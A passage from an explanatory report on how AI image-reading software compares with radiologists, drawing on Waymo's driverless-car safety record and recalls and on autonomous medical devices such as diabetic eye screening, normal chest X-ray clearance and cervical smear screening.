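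The models were much weaker at planning treatment. When Ning and colleagues gave them the diagnosis and asked for a treatment plan, no model scored above 49.2.

DeepRare, a system from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, ranks the rare diseases that a patient might have. It identified them more accurately than experienced clinicians did, according to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* (2026). Recognising a rare disease from a patient's whole record is a different skill from noticing it in an image, but it is part of the expert's job, and software may already be better at it.

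### Stopping at the first abnormality

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on cases from ordinary practice, mostly in orthopaedics. The systems were given an image and a short history, and had to interpret both and usually propose a plan. An orthopaedic surgeon marked the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians checked the marks. The best two systems passed 8 of 32 cases, and all seven systems failed the same 11.

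The most dangerous errors with images were partial readings, in which a system found one abnormality and stopped looking. On an X-ray with a broken thighbone and a broken kneecap, only two of the seven systems identified both fractures. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed a second, less obvious fracture. Human readers also sometimes stop too soon. Datta and colleagues describe this habit in GPT-5 and call it premature closure.

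AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports a similar weakness. In a test on X-rays, CT and ultrasound, GPT-5's omission rate was 22.2%, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5 had better results for all three types of image, so a model can improve overall and still leave out more.

ClinEdge also gives a reason to doubt that a second AI opinion would help. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures had been unrelated. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. No system expressed doubt about a case it went on to fail.

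These results are easy to over-read, mainly because no doctors attempted the cases. Sharma and colleagues write that a surgical trainee should be able to handle them, but they have not yet checked. They chose each case because it had a feature they expected to defeat a system that only matches patterns. Six patients appear twice, once in a multiple-choice question and once in an open one, so there are only 26 different scenarios. Sharma and colleagues may also sell evaluations on the unpublished cases to AI developers, which gives them an interest in a test that current models fail.

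### Why the tests disagree

The software did best when someone had already named the possibilities. This may matter most for rare diseases, because a radiologist who has not thought of a disease for ten years may fail to consider it but recognise it when someone mentions it. A list with 79 sliders provides that reminder. Software does not depend on reminders, and it can check every entry without fatigue. RadLE supplied no list, and in its first version the radiologists did much better than the software.

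The format of a question can change the result even for the same patient. In ClinEdge, 16 of 42 verdicts changed between the multiple-choice and open versions of a case, with ten favouring the open version and six favouring multiple choice. Datta and colleagues mention an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on exam-style questions from the Radiological Society of North America, statistically level with expert radiologists. GPT-5 later scored 30% on RadLE.

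The choice of cases can favour either side. RadLE included only cases that two radiologists judged to have a single clear diagnosis that the image alone could support. This favours radiologists, because it would have excluded images that software could interpret but experts could not. Another Alibaba system looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, and these cases favour software. According to 新智元, radiologists did not use such scans to look for this cancer because it is practically invisible to them. In one check of 20,530 patients, the system found 31 lesions that doctors had missed.

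None of these studies compared radiologists with AI on truly rare findings at their natural rate. To collect 100 patients with a condition that appears in 1 scan out of 5,000, researchers would need about 500,000 scans, and they would have to establish each diagnosis without relying on the radiologists or the AI being tested. Mixing known cases of many rare diseases with ordinary scans would be much less work, but the radiologists would soon notice the many unusual cases, and people look harder for things they expect to find.

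The evidence suggests that rarity alone is a poor guide to whether radiologists or software will do better. Software can do well on a rare finding that looks distinctive or is on its list, and poorly on a common one in an awkward image. In these tests, radiologists' clearest advantage was in reaching a specific diagnosis from a difficult image without a list, and in knowing when they could not.

### How fast the gap is closing

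On RadLE's original 50 cases, the best score by a general-purpose model rose from 30% in August 2025, when the team tested GPT-5, to between 51% and 57% in November. The cases, prompt and marking were the same. The developers wrote that progress was "happening in radiology faster than many of us expected".

Gemini 3 Pro came close to radiologists' accuracy in RadLE 2.0, after trailing them by at least 26 points in the first test. Because the model was the same, the gap must have narrowed mainly because of the new cases or the new group of radiologists, so the result does not show that AI caught up. Newer models in the second test, including Claude Fable 5, did not exceed Gemini 3 Pro's raw accuracy, perhaps partly because they more often declined to guess, which lowers accuracy but gains points under the main scoring rule. The developers plan to add new models to RadLE 2.0 as they appear.

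Systems that learn from radiology reports have also improved a lot. CheXzero could rank chest X-rays for 79 conditions, but its developers' colleagues did not think it ready to make decisions. Two years after that comparison, RADAR was more accurate than most of the radiologists in its test, on scans that contain far more information than an X-ray. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that young doctors there fear the abdominal group more than any other, and that even a senior radiologist needs 20 to 30 minutes for one of these scans.

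## What does autonomous driving show about rare situations?

Medical studies include too few cases of very rare diseases to show whether people or software handle them better. Driving provides far more data. Waymo's driverless taxis were covering more than four million miles a week in February 2026, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). By September they were carrying passengers in 14 American cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

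Driving also has a long tail of rare situations. Most miles are uneventful, but sooner or later a driver meets a flooded road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress in the fast lane. Nobody can practise for all of these situations, and a mistake in any of them can kill someone.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars have trouble with the long tail of unusual situations because dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They call this the curse of rarity and name medical diagnosis as another field that has the same problem.

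The first effect is on learning. At each step of training, a program calculates how each example would change the network's internal numbers, then applies the average of those changes. In Liu and Feng's simplified account, ordinary driving provides no information about avoiding crashes, so its changes cancel out in the long run, but in any one step they cancel only partly and leave noise. The useful changes come from the few dangerous events.

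Liu and Feng compare averaging over all the data with counting only the dangerous events and treating everything else as zero. Both methods give the right answer on average, but the first is much noisier. If dangerous events make up a share ρ of the data, then

variance with all the data ≥ (1 ÷ ρ) × variance with only the dangerous events.

Variance measures how widely an estimate scatters around the right answer, and it shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. If one event in a million is dangerous, a developer who uses all the data therefore needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision. This assumes that a typical change is about as large in ordinary driving as in a dangerous event, which is most plausible early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random.

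The obvious remedy is to train only on dangerous events, which requires someone to decide which events those are. Liu and Feng point out that the network needs both crashes and near misses, so that it learns what worked as well as what failed. A medical detector similarly needs examples of harmless variants that look like disease, and Samsung's lung nodule software apparently did not get enough of them.

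Rare situations are also hard to test for. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles, a test of 100,000 miles will probably not include it, so passing the test is weak evidence that the car can handle it.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is the solution of

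(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, though the true rate may be far lower. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out an unacceptable failure rate with this confidence, the tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with that rate would have failed about three times on average.

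In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, their operator would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. With one death along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at its pace of February 2026, would cover 275 million miles in 16 months.

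The same arithmetic applies to images. Suppose a tester wants to show that a detector's sensitivity is above 95%. A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would detect the finding in 58 affected patients in a row 5.1% of the time, and in 59 in a row 4.8% of the time. The tester therefore needs 59 detections without a miss to bring that chance below 5%. The table also shows what happens if the detector misses one or two patients.

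| Patients missed | Patients with the disease needed | Scans needed if 1 in 100 has it | Scans needed if 1 in 10,000 has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 590,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 930,000 |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 1,240,000 |

Even a good detector could easily fail the shortest test, which requires detecting the finding in 59 patients in a row. A detector with a true sensitivity of 97% would pass only about 17% of the time.

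Developers can search the archives of many hospitals for known cases instead of scanning 590,000 new people. But somebody noticed those cases, so they may be easier to spot than average, and they exclude patients whose disease everybody missed.

Radiologists have not passed this test either. A radiologist who reads 20,000 scans a year would see only about two patients annually with a disease found in 1 in 10,000 scans, and would need almost 30 years to see 59. Hospitals trust radiologists with such diseases because of their training and general record, without statistical proof for each disease.

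### The crash record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a person at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so researchers could still learn little from a count of deaths about how much safer the cars are.

Waymo therefore relies mainly on crashes that cause injuries, which are more common. It compares its cars' crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes each reduction as a percentage and as a number of crashes, and the approximate totals in this table are derived from those two figures.

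| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

A count of three crashes could easily be higher or lower by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which would put the reduction in the worst crashes between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement, if the human benchmark is fair.

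This is the company's own analysis, but it has some independent support. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, though in Austin they had more. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures therefore do not show how the cars would do on an unmapped country road.

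A crash count also leaves out dangerous mistakes that hurt nobody. A car could be much safer than human drivers on average and still do worse than most of them in one situation, much as the collapsed-lung detector scored well overall but did badly on patients without a chest drain.

### Limits and remote help

Waymo reduces the number of unusual situations its cars face by limiting where and when they drive. Engineers class its system as Level 4 automation, which drives without human intervention, but only in specified areas or conditions. The intended use of a medical device restricts the device in a similar way.

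When a car within these limits meets a situation its software cannot resolve, it can send a question to a remote assistant. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They answer specific questions and offer advice, which the driving software can accept or reject. They do not monitor the cars continuously or drive them. A specialised team in the United States deals with the emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

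This resembles referral in medicine, though the share of situations that need a person is not public. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety record is due to the software and how much to the human assistants.

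Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told Markey that they can take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. In customers' own cars, by contrast, the driver has to supervise the "Full Self-Driving" feature constantly.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for basing half of its assistants overseas, some of them in the Philippines, and for requiring only a local driving licence there. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds one way for the overseas assistants, compared with 150 for those in the United States. According to the report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. Delay should matter more for Tesla, whose staff can drive the car remotely, but Tesla gave no figures for it.

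Remote help fails when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant for confirmation. That evening, the cars sent so many requests that the assistants fell behind, and cars waiting for answers blocked junctions on streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

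If each question takes an assistant 30 seconds, seventy assistants can answer 140 questions a minute, which may be enough on a normal day. But if 500 cars reach dark traffic lights in the same minute, the last will wait more than three and a half minutes, and other cars will have joined the queue by then. A hospital whose software refers unfamiliar scans to radiologists could have the same problem if, for example, a new scanner suddenly made hundreds of ordinary scans look unfamiliar.

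### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. The company explained why in a filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

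Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps its cars from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

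The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more common. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles. In December Waymo declared a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means new software or new restrictions. The recall filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

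The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more passings, 19 in all, and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, according to an email from NHTSA to the company. In one case a student was still in the road, and five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software, according to The Robot Report.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

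Markey's office cited this case to challenge the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and that criticism seems justified. The office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing did not cause this error. Human drivers did no better, since five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus were not Waymo's.

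In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

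The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but the bus fault arrived with an update and was on the road for about two months. Even at four million miles a week, that is only about 35 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the rule would show only that the death rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate. Adding the miles driven with earlier software would lower this limit but provide no evidence about the new fault. Medical software has the same problem whenever its developer updates it.

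### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. Its software detected the water and identified the road as possibly impassable, but the car only slowed down. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

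Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company had no final fix when it filed. As an interim remedy, it had changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the accident to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

This remedy depends on someone predicting the flood. On 20 May an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash flood alerts that Waymo was relying on. By the next day Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that the pause was right for the moment,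 but that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

Closed freeway lanes have been harder to handle. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

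The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 lane entries, but at the end of November it still had no permanent solution.

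Waymo filed a second recall at the same time, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had corrected that software by 6 November.

In several of these failures, the main problem was how the software weighed two considerations against each other in an unusual situation. The San Antonio car detected the water. The cars in Austin had stopped or were stopping for the buses, but then gave too much weight to keeping out of their way. Better detection would not have prevented these mistakes. A radiologist also has to weigh two considerations after finding a small lump in the lung of a frail 90-year-old, for whom the investigation may be more dangerous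 than the lump.

### Why driverless cars came first

In 2022 Liu and Feng wrote that no car of Waymo's type was commercially available and that driverless cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Within four years, Waymo had a large commercial service and far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The recalls show that it achieved this without solving the long tail of rare situations. Rare situations alone are therefore not enough to keep a human in the job, and something else must help explain why most radiology reports still need a radiologist's signature.

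Whether the software can detect that it needs help may matter more than whether it can stop and ask for it. A scan can wait too, usually more safely than a car on a freeway, so if stopping were the main difference, radiology should have been easier to automate. A car can brake for an object in the road without identifying it, but a detector may classify a scan showing an unfamiliar disease as normal and therefore not request help. Cars can make this mistake as well, and the one in San Antonio kept going even though it had detected the danger.

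A better explanation is that feedback comes faster in driving than in medical imaging. A car's operator learns of a crash almost at once and has a recording of what led up to it. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, and it began installing the school bus correction 44 days after the first known case. If software misses a small tumour, the patient may not find out for years, and may then go to another hospital where nobody connects the diagnosis with the old scan. By then the developer may have sold the faulty version to hundreds of hospitals.

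Driving errors can also go unnoticed when nobody gets hurt. The Austin buses carried cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, and without them the district might have noticed far fewer cases. Hospitals could similarly look for missed disease by comparing old scans with later diagnoses, as Maiter and colleagues did in Sheffield, though this would be slower and more expensive than using cameras on buses.

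Driving also calls for a narrower range of responses than radiology. Situations on the road vary enormously, but a car can only steer, brake, accelerate or stay where it is. A driverless car that mistakes a fallen branch for a piece of furniture will therefore probably still go round it safely. A radiologist chooses among thousands of possible diagnoses, and two that look almost the same on a scan may need opposite treatments. If software mistakes a tumour for an infection, for example, the patient may be sent home with antibiotics.

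Developers can narrow the radiologist's task, as Waymo narrows the driver's, by limiting a system to one type of image and one group of patients. But these limits do not keep unexpected findings out of the images. Waymo can refuse a trip to an unmapped town, and the passenger will find another way to get there, whereas a chest X-ray given to a system that checks for pneumonia may also show a tumour.

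The incentives also differ. A taxi needs its driver for the whole journey, so replacing 43 drivers with one assistant saves much labour. The radiologists at Northwestern spent about three minutes on an X-ray, so removing them from the easy cases would save only those minutes, and the hospital would still need them for the rest. Waymo also owns its cars and can restrict the whole fleet in a day, whereas a medical software company sells to hospitals that run their own systems, and the law usually holds a doctor responsible for the report.

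Breadth and slow feedback probably explain the most, but they do not apply equally across radiology. Patients with a missed wrist fracture often return within weeks because the wrist still hurts, so a hospital could learn fairly quickly how often the software was wrong. For fractures, the better reason to keep a radiologist is that the same X-ray may also show a bone tumour.

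## Where has the human already been removed?

A few medical devices already read images without a human reader. Regulators have authorised each one for a narrow intended use, which specifies the patients, the images and the question the device answers. The best established check for eye disease in people with diabetes.

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

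In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, for use in places such as family doctors' offices. The decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. The software checks only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

A staff member photographs each eye twice, and one program checks whether the four photographs show the right area clearly enough. If not, the staff member retakes them. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the pupils with eye drops and tries again. Other programs then look for typical signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a final program combines their outputs. A positive result means referral to an eye specialist, and a negative one means another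 test in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

The FDA's decision rested partly on a trial paid for by the manufacturer. In 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a second set of images, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. An outside firm held the software so that the manufacturer could not alter it during the trial.

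The centre was able to grade 852 participants.

| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Image quality insufficient | 10 | 23 |

Without the bottom row, sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. The figures usually quoted, 87.2% and 90.7%, are statistically adjusted, partly because the trial recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

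Under the FDA's instructions, a patient without a result needs a repeat test or a referral. If everyone in the bottom row and everyone who tested positive had gone to a specialist, specialists would have seen 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) and 88 people without it. The other 581 participants (68%) would have gone home without an expert looking at their eyes. Of these, 25 had more than mild retinopathy, but none had the most advanced form, in which fragile new vessels grow and can bleed.

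Eye specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, measured against the same grading scale.

### Who and what the eye test leaves out

The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and people with a history of retinal surgery or laser treatment. These patients need to see a specialist whatever the software finds, and some might not go because of a negative result.

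A person who tests negative may still have a different eye disease. The FDA warns that the software does not screen for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and is a particular risk for people with diabetes. The Wisconsin centre noted a possible sign of glaucoma in 11 of the 819 participants who had both a grade and a software result. Six of the 11 tested negative, as did 13 of the 26 participants with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, an age-related loss of central vision. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six with possible glaucoma had the disease. They argue that the evidence for early detection is strong for retinopathy but not for these other diseases.

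The software's performance also depends on whether hospitals use it as the FDA intended. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not use eye drops or retake photographs the software had rejected, and they included children and people who already had severe retinopathy. The staff could not photograph 10.5% of the patients, and the software could not analyse the photographs of another 26.1%. If those patients had gone to a specialist along with everyone the software graded as moderate or severe, only 46% of all the patients would have avoided a referral.

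Failures were more common among patients who were more likely to need help. Patients who received a result had an average age of 46, compared with over 60 for those who did not. Staff could not get a full set of images from half of the patients with known swelling at the centre of the left retina. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination, the software's grade was too severe for 41.0% of the patients it graded and too mild for 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimation the safer error, though it takes up specialists' time.

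### How widely the eye test is used

*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (Shah, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) searched the records of almost five million Americans with diabetes. Between 2019 and 2023, 4.2% of them had retinal imaging for retinopathy, and AI did the screening for 2.2% of those, according to AOP's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024). That is about 4,600 people, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the total. Obstacles to adoption included cost, lack of awareness and the difficulty of fitting the software into existing systems. The search relied on a billing code, so it would have missed tests that clinics did not bill for.

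Use has probably grown since then. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for its results, which is unusual. Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance.

Scotland's national screening programme for diabetic retinopathy has used automated triage since 2011, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The software replaced the first of the programme's human graders, and only images with suspected disease go to a person. This reduced manual grading by more than 35%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*.

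England has not followed, although researchers there compared eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, against 96.4% for the human graders who read the images first. They differed much more in false alarms, flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no retinopathy. Across England's 2.2 million annual screenings, AI would take between 26% and 77% of visits off the graders' list, depending on the system.

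### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Automating normal chest X-ray reports is a bigger step than automating a test for one eye disease, because a normal report covers everything in the image. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal chest X-rays on its own. Nash and colleagues describe it as the first autonomous reporting product to receive a class IIb mark, which covers medium- to high-risk devices. ChestLink reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist, so it does not have to diagnose anything.

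Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, 20% of them abnormal, and uses software with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 40%. The software correctly clears 3,200 of the 8,000 normal X-rays and mistakenly clears 20 of the 2,000 abnormal ones. The radiologists then have 6,780 X-rays to read instead of 10,000, but about 1 in 160 of the cleared X-rays shows an abnormality that nobody has seen.

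Radiologists would have missed some of those 20 as well. The hospital reports in the Danish team's 2024 study had a sensitivity of 87.2%. At that rate, radiologists would have caught about 17 of the 20, or fewer if the X-rays that software misses are also hard for people.

The risk to a cleared patient depends heavily on prevalence:

share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)].

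With the same software, about 1 in 18 cleared X-rays would be abnormal in a hospital where 70% of all X-rays are abnormal. At a screening centre where 5% are abnormal, the figure would be about 1 in 760.

### The Danish studies

The Danish team's 2023 study used software called ChestLink, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It could have reported 11.6% of outpatient X-rays on its own, according to RSNA, compared with 7.8% across all patients.

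The hospitals' own reports had a sensitivity of 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Comparing the software with these reports probably overstates its advantage, because radiologists may have noticed many findings that met the study's strict definition of abnormal but decided they weren't worth reporting. The difference was smaller for critical abnormalities, with a sensitivity of 99.8% for the software and 93.5% for the reports.

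In the 2024 study, Plesner's team adapted a commercial product to estimate the probability that each X-ray contained something worth reporting, then tried three thresholds. The percentages of unremarkable X-rays cleared come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, and the other columns are calculated from the number of X-rays in the study.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Other X-rays cleared by mistake | Unremarkable X-rays gained per extra mistake |
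|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | – |
| 99% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 15 |
| 98% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 3 |

Moving from the top row to the middle one saves a lot of work for each additional mistake, but moving from the middle to the bottom saves very little. It is hard to see why a hospital would choose the bottom row.

At the same sensitivity, the software made more critical misses than the hospitals' reports. Plesner therefore concludes that software that issues normal reports by itself "has to be more sensitive than the radiologist" (HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x-ray*). In another study, radiologists were generally better than AI at identifying lung diseases. Plesner said after that study that AI was effective at identifying normal X-rays but should not make diagnoses on its own (RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying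 Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*).

Both Danish studies of normal X-rays used images from January 2020 that radiologists had already reported, so no patient's care depended on the software. Plesner has called for a trial on new patients before hospitals adopt the software widely.

### Larger tests of chest X-ray software

Several larger studies have tested other products. The table uses counts from the review by Vasilev and colleagues, with the Danish study of ChestLink for comparison.

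| Setting | X-rays that were abnormal | Sensitivity | X-rays cleared | Abnormal among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 130 | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital | 61% | 97.6% | 5,989 | 1 in 20 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 936,252 | 1 in 1,250 |

The visa software had the lowest sensitivity of the three but also the lowest share of mistakes among the X-rays it cleared, mainly because few applicants had anything wrong. The studies also defined "abnormal" differently, and the review rates all three at high risk of bias, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the overall pattern.

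The review's most impressive result comes from a Moscow study of 575,549 screening X-rays, which appears to be the reviewers' own. The reported sensitivity is 99.9%, with no false alarms. That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormal chest, although according to the review, only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays usually show disease. Every X-ray the software flagged was probably counted as abnormal. The more useful figure is the software's 290 mistakes among the 315,491 X-rays it cleared, or about 1 in 1,100.

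*Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* tested software on 14,057 outpatients. The software correctly cleared 20.6% of the X-rays and wrongly cleared 0.3%, none of them with a critical finding. The study still recommends that a radiologist give the cleared X-rays a quicker reading.

### Cervical smears

For most of the twentieth century, technicians screened cervical smears by looking through a microscope for a few abnormal cells among tens of thousands of normal ones. American law requires laboratories to re-screen at least 10% of the smears their technicians call normal. In 1995 the FDA approved a machine called AutoPap to choose smears for re-screening. In 1998 it allowed laboratories to use AutoPap before technicians examined the slides. The machine scored every slide, and the laboratory could file the lowest-scoring ones, up to 25% of the total, without anyone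 examining them. Technicians screened the rest.

AutoPap began by checking people's work and took over part of it three years later, two decades before the FDA authorised IDx-DR and long before deep learning. Cervical cancer usually takes years to develop and women have repeated tests, so a later smear would often reveal what an earlier one had missed.

A rival system that the FDA approved in 2003 instead keeps a technician on every case, but speeds up the work by selecting 22 areas of each slide to examine. Several countries have since replaced the smear as the first test with a laboratory test for human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Technicians there now examine cells only from women who test positive, so the change of test removed far more human reading than AutoPap did.

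### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Computers have interpreted ECGs routinely for decades, and many machines print a diagnosis above the trace before any doctor has seen it. But in 2007 the American Heart Association and two other professional bodies stated that a physician should check every computer report and correct it if necessary.

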